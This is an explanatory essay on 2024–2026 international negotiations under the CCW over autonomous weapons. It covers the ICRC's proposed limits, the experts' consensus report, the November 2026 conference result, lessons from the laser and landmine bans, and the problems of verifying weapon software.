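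A weapon is unpredictable if its users can't foresee even roughly what it will strike. For a similar reason, Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. The ban on targeting people would cover quadcopters like the ones in Kokhanovskyy's account but not a weapon that targets tanks, even though destroying a tank often kills the crew. One reason to treat people differently is that soldiers become protected as soon as they surrender or are badly wounded, and a machine may not detect the change.

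For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use. In a working paper for the experts' final session, the ICRC (2026) also proposed limiting their targets to "military objectives by nature", things that are military in themselves, such as tanks and warships. The law of war also permits attacks on ordinary objects that an enemy has put to military use, such as a house with a sniper in it, but under the ICRC's proposal an autonomous weapon could not attack them. The Phalanx and the Harpy could probably stay in service with limits, but a drone could not select a petrol station as a target, even if army lorries sometimes refuelled there.

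### What the experts agreed in September

The CCW's group of governmental experts spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 working out what an agreement might contain. It adopted its report by consensus, officially on 4 September 2026, though the meeting ran into the early hours of the next day.

The report's key phrase on the human role is "control and human judgment". Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, told the preparatory meeting that the report requires both to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". There, "human" clearly describes both nouns, but in the new phrase it might describe only "judgment". According to a United Nations transcript,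 Greece preferred the original wording but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

The new phrase doesn't settle how much control is enough. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey declared before the adoption that the words set no legal standard beyond the existing law of war and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that a weapon could perform autonomous functions within limits a person had authorised beforehand. This position is close to the American standard and far from Article 36's demand for control over individual attacks. Governments with either view could accept the phrase, which helped the group to agree but means that the words alone would not stop a strike like the one in Trabucco's story.

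The group was more exact about which weapons it meant. In den Bosch stated for the record that the group's description depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, whatever its designers intended. A drone with an unused autonomous mode would therefore count, whereas under the American directive it fits two categories at once. He also explained that people can select a "specific group of targets" only by determining the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they give the weapon a class of objects and it selects which ones to attack, it is autonomous. The group called this a working characterization, so states can still change it.

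Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what was cut from the text and blames certain states, including Russia and the United States. The final version omits ethical considerations, the design and development of the weapons, and the technical qualities of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It does require people to be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. But without the word "predictability", it gives less support to the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons.

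The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of an earlier session that week, records In den Bosch's explanation for deleting another paragraph, which dealt with manufacturing among other things. He said some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties they already had.

These cuts matter because, if the decisive choices come early, an agreement needs to apply to engineers and buyers as well as commanders. The report still includes legal reviews and measures to reduce risk at several stages of a weapon's life, but it contains less about design than the drafts did.

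The talks also leave out targeting software as long as a person approves each strike, so even an excellent treaty on autonomous weapons might not have covered Lavender or Maven. SIPRI (2025) warned that states may be missing an opportunity to align these talks with broader discussions on military AI.

### How consensus shaped the November result

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. They had wide support. In October, 163 states had backed a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons, and the coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states during the conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*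 (2026).

But General Assembly resolutions do not bind anyone. The CCW can produce binding law, but any one of its 128 parties can block it.

The United States wanted voluntary norms, and The Science Diplomat reported in November that Washington had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) cites a senior diplomat who said the US position had been hardening for about six months, and two others who said Washington had formally asked at least six governments to support its view of the experts' draft. Russia went further in November and blocked the agenda on the first day.

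Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, followed the text through the last two nights of the conference. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes these steps:

- On Thursday evening, the operative words were all in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed. One proposal was to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate".
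- On Friday afternoon, the proposal was to negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand.
- After midnight, this became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
- At about 2:00, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
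- By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it binds them. The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a significant step forward. The ICRC said it regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

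The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter less than the hours spent on it suggest, since the experts can write the same articles under either verb. The more serious loss is that no state has committed to a binding result. Russia and the United States can block the draft in 2028, or accept it but refuse to make it binding.

The one advantage of consensus is that the states most likely to use the weapons will have agreed to any text it produces. But a government with a veto has little reason to accept a rule that would make it give anything up. Consensus therefore tends to produce rules that describe what the major military powers already do and so don't constrain them.

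Supporters of a treaty have two ways around the veto. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (Stop Killer Robots, 2026) points to Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties, at least 65, can call a negotiating conference. But the conference must adopt protocols in the same way as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so an opponent could attend and claim a veto there too. The other way is to negotiate outside the CCW among willing states, as happened with landmines.

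### Lasers and landmines

In October 1995 the CCW's parties adopted a protocol that bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company was already marketing such a laser, and that year the Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that critics thought could blind soldiers. No army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale since. The ICRC cites this as proof that a ban can work if states agree on it early.

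The laser ban was also unusually easy to obey. Armies had few blinding lasers and could attack the same soldiers in other ways. They kept the lasers they valued most, because the protocol allows range-finders and lasers aimed at optical equipment, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident. We can't tell how many armies would have bought blinding lasers without the ban.

Anti-personnel landmines were harder to ban because armies had used them for decades and considered them useful. In 1996 the CCW's member states, which decide by consensus, agreed only to limits such as self-destruction requirements. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate separately, and 14 months later, in December 1997, 122 of them signed a complete ban in Ottawa. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

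The parties to the Ottawa treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in the weapon has almost stopped. According to the Landmine Monitor, an annual report by campaigners, recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine in 2013. Peace in several heavily mined countries and the work of clearance teams also contributed to this fall. But the destroyed stockpiles are direct evidence of constraint, because governments gave up weapons that many of their generals wanted to keep.

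The ban held less well once governments felt threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal in 2025, citing the danger from Russia, which has mined large parts of Ukraine. All five had left the treaty by the end of February 2026. Ukraine could not leave this way during the war, because a party that is at war when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the text does not provide for.

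These departures show that a treaty can't stop a government from leaving when it thinks its survival is at stake, but that leaving takes more effort than rewriting a directive. Each of the five had to give public notice and wait six months, and their parliaments debated the decision. They could have kept a secret stock of mines but left openly instead, which suggests that they took the obligation seriously while it lasted.

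Autonomous weapons as a whole resemble landmines more than lasers, because dozens of militaries already have some and a small country facing a large army has good reason to want more. Weapons that choose individual people to kill are closer to lasers, because they have not spread widely. ABC News reports that Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations to start by the end of 2026. The longer states wait, the more armies will have to give up under a ban on these weapons, especially since the war in Ukraine is pushing both sides to test them.

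### Checking a weapon's software

Neither the laser protocol nor the Ottawa treaty has a permanent team of inspectors. Other states learn of violations mostly from the evidence left behind. Investigators can dig up and photograph a buried mine, and doctors can recognise laser injuries to the eye. But a drone strike leaves much the same wreckage whether a pilot or software chose the target.

Inspectors may not be able to tell from a weapon itself whether it needs human approval to attack. An operator-supervised drone may already have the camera, computer and software to attack alone, and a single setting may be all that makes it wait for approval. Someone can change that setting in seconds and change it back before an inspector arrives.

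Inspecting more drones would not solve this. If 1 percent of a very large fleet carries banned software, inspectors who check 300 drones at random have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one drone that does (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). But the army could load the software onto every drone the night after the inspection.

Defining the weapons by what they can do makes an inspector's job slightly easier, because the inspector need not prove that anyone meant to use the autonomous mode. But a software update can add the capability later. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants in a January 2026 online consultation worried that developers update AI systems continuously, and wanted the text to deal with changes after a weapon enters service.

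A ban on targeting people is also difficult to verify, because a drone has to recognise people whether it is built to hold fire near civilians or to attack soldiers. Finding that its software can detect people therefore doesn't show whether it would avoid or attack them.

The December draft would also have let states keep prohibited weapons for training and for developing countermeasures, in "the minimum quantity necessary". This exception can work for cluster bombs, which inspectors can count, but it works much less well for software, because one lawful copy is enough to equip a whole fleet.

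Some checking is still possible. Captured weapons will continue to provide evidence, as the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia did, though a careful army will encrypt the computers in its weapons. States could also agree to keep tamper-resistant records of each weapon's software and settings, and to show the relevant records to an outside body after a disputed strike. That would reveal much less than opening their code to rivals. But Turkey already objects to any reading of the report that would require it to share source code or training data, and the Pentagon has not released even its own inquiry into Minab.

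The limits on where and how long a weapon can operate matter most for civilians, but they may be the hardest rules to check. An inspector can look for a forbidden mode in a drone, but compliance with these limits depends on what a commander chose on a particular day.

### The case against a treaty

The United States, Russia, India and Turkey argue that the existing law of war is enough to govern autonomous weapons. But states disagree about what its duties of distinction and precaution require of someone using such a weapon. For example, a commander might approve an area of four square kilometres and let a drone search for and attack targets there for an hour. Roff and Moyes would say that no human has judged the individual attacks, but Turkey's reading of the law might allow them. Austria warned the preparatory meeting of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

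The fact that the law places duties on states and individuals, not on machines, is a weaker reason for new rules, because a treaty would do the same. In March, according to ThePrint, In den Bosch described the view that the lack of duties on machines leaves accountability gaps to close. A treaty could, however, add detail, such as a limit on how long a weapon may search without a new human decision.

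Russia's delegate also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. The ICRC replies that the promoters of new weapons often promise precision, and that civilians have not fared better in today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts. This is a fair warning about such promises, but it doesn't show that precision is useless, since an army can use accurate weapons under very permissive rules and still harm many civilians.

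A better reply is that the two-part design would still allow precise machines, such as a weapon that identifies tanks more reliably than soldiers do. The argument has force mainly against the ban on targeting people, because if machines became clearly better than soldiers at telling fighters from civilians, the ban could lead to more deaths. Even Heller doubts that machines will ever reach that standard in dense cities. If they did, states would have to amend the treaty, and under the CCW's rules a single government could block that too.

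The most serious objection is that rivals would cheat. A state that obeyed the treaty might face an enemy whose drones violated it, and because violations are so hard to detect, it might learn this only in battle. The danger varies with the rule. The ICRC's proposal would let armies keep autonomous air defence, where they most need speed, so a cheat would gain little there. They could also keep weapons that target tanks and radars. Obeying the ban on targeting people would be a greater disadvantage, particularly for a country with too few soldiers to guard a long border, and such a country might leave the treaty as Finland left the ban on mines.

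A protocol to the CCW would at least be slow to leave. A party has to give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the fighting is over. A government that expected a war would have to withdraw well beforehand, while its neighbours and voters could still respond.
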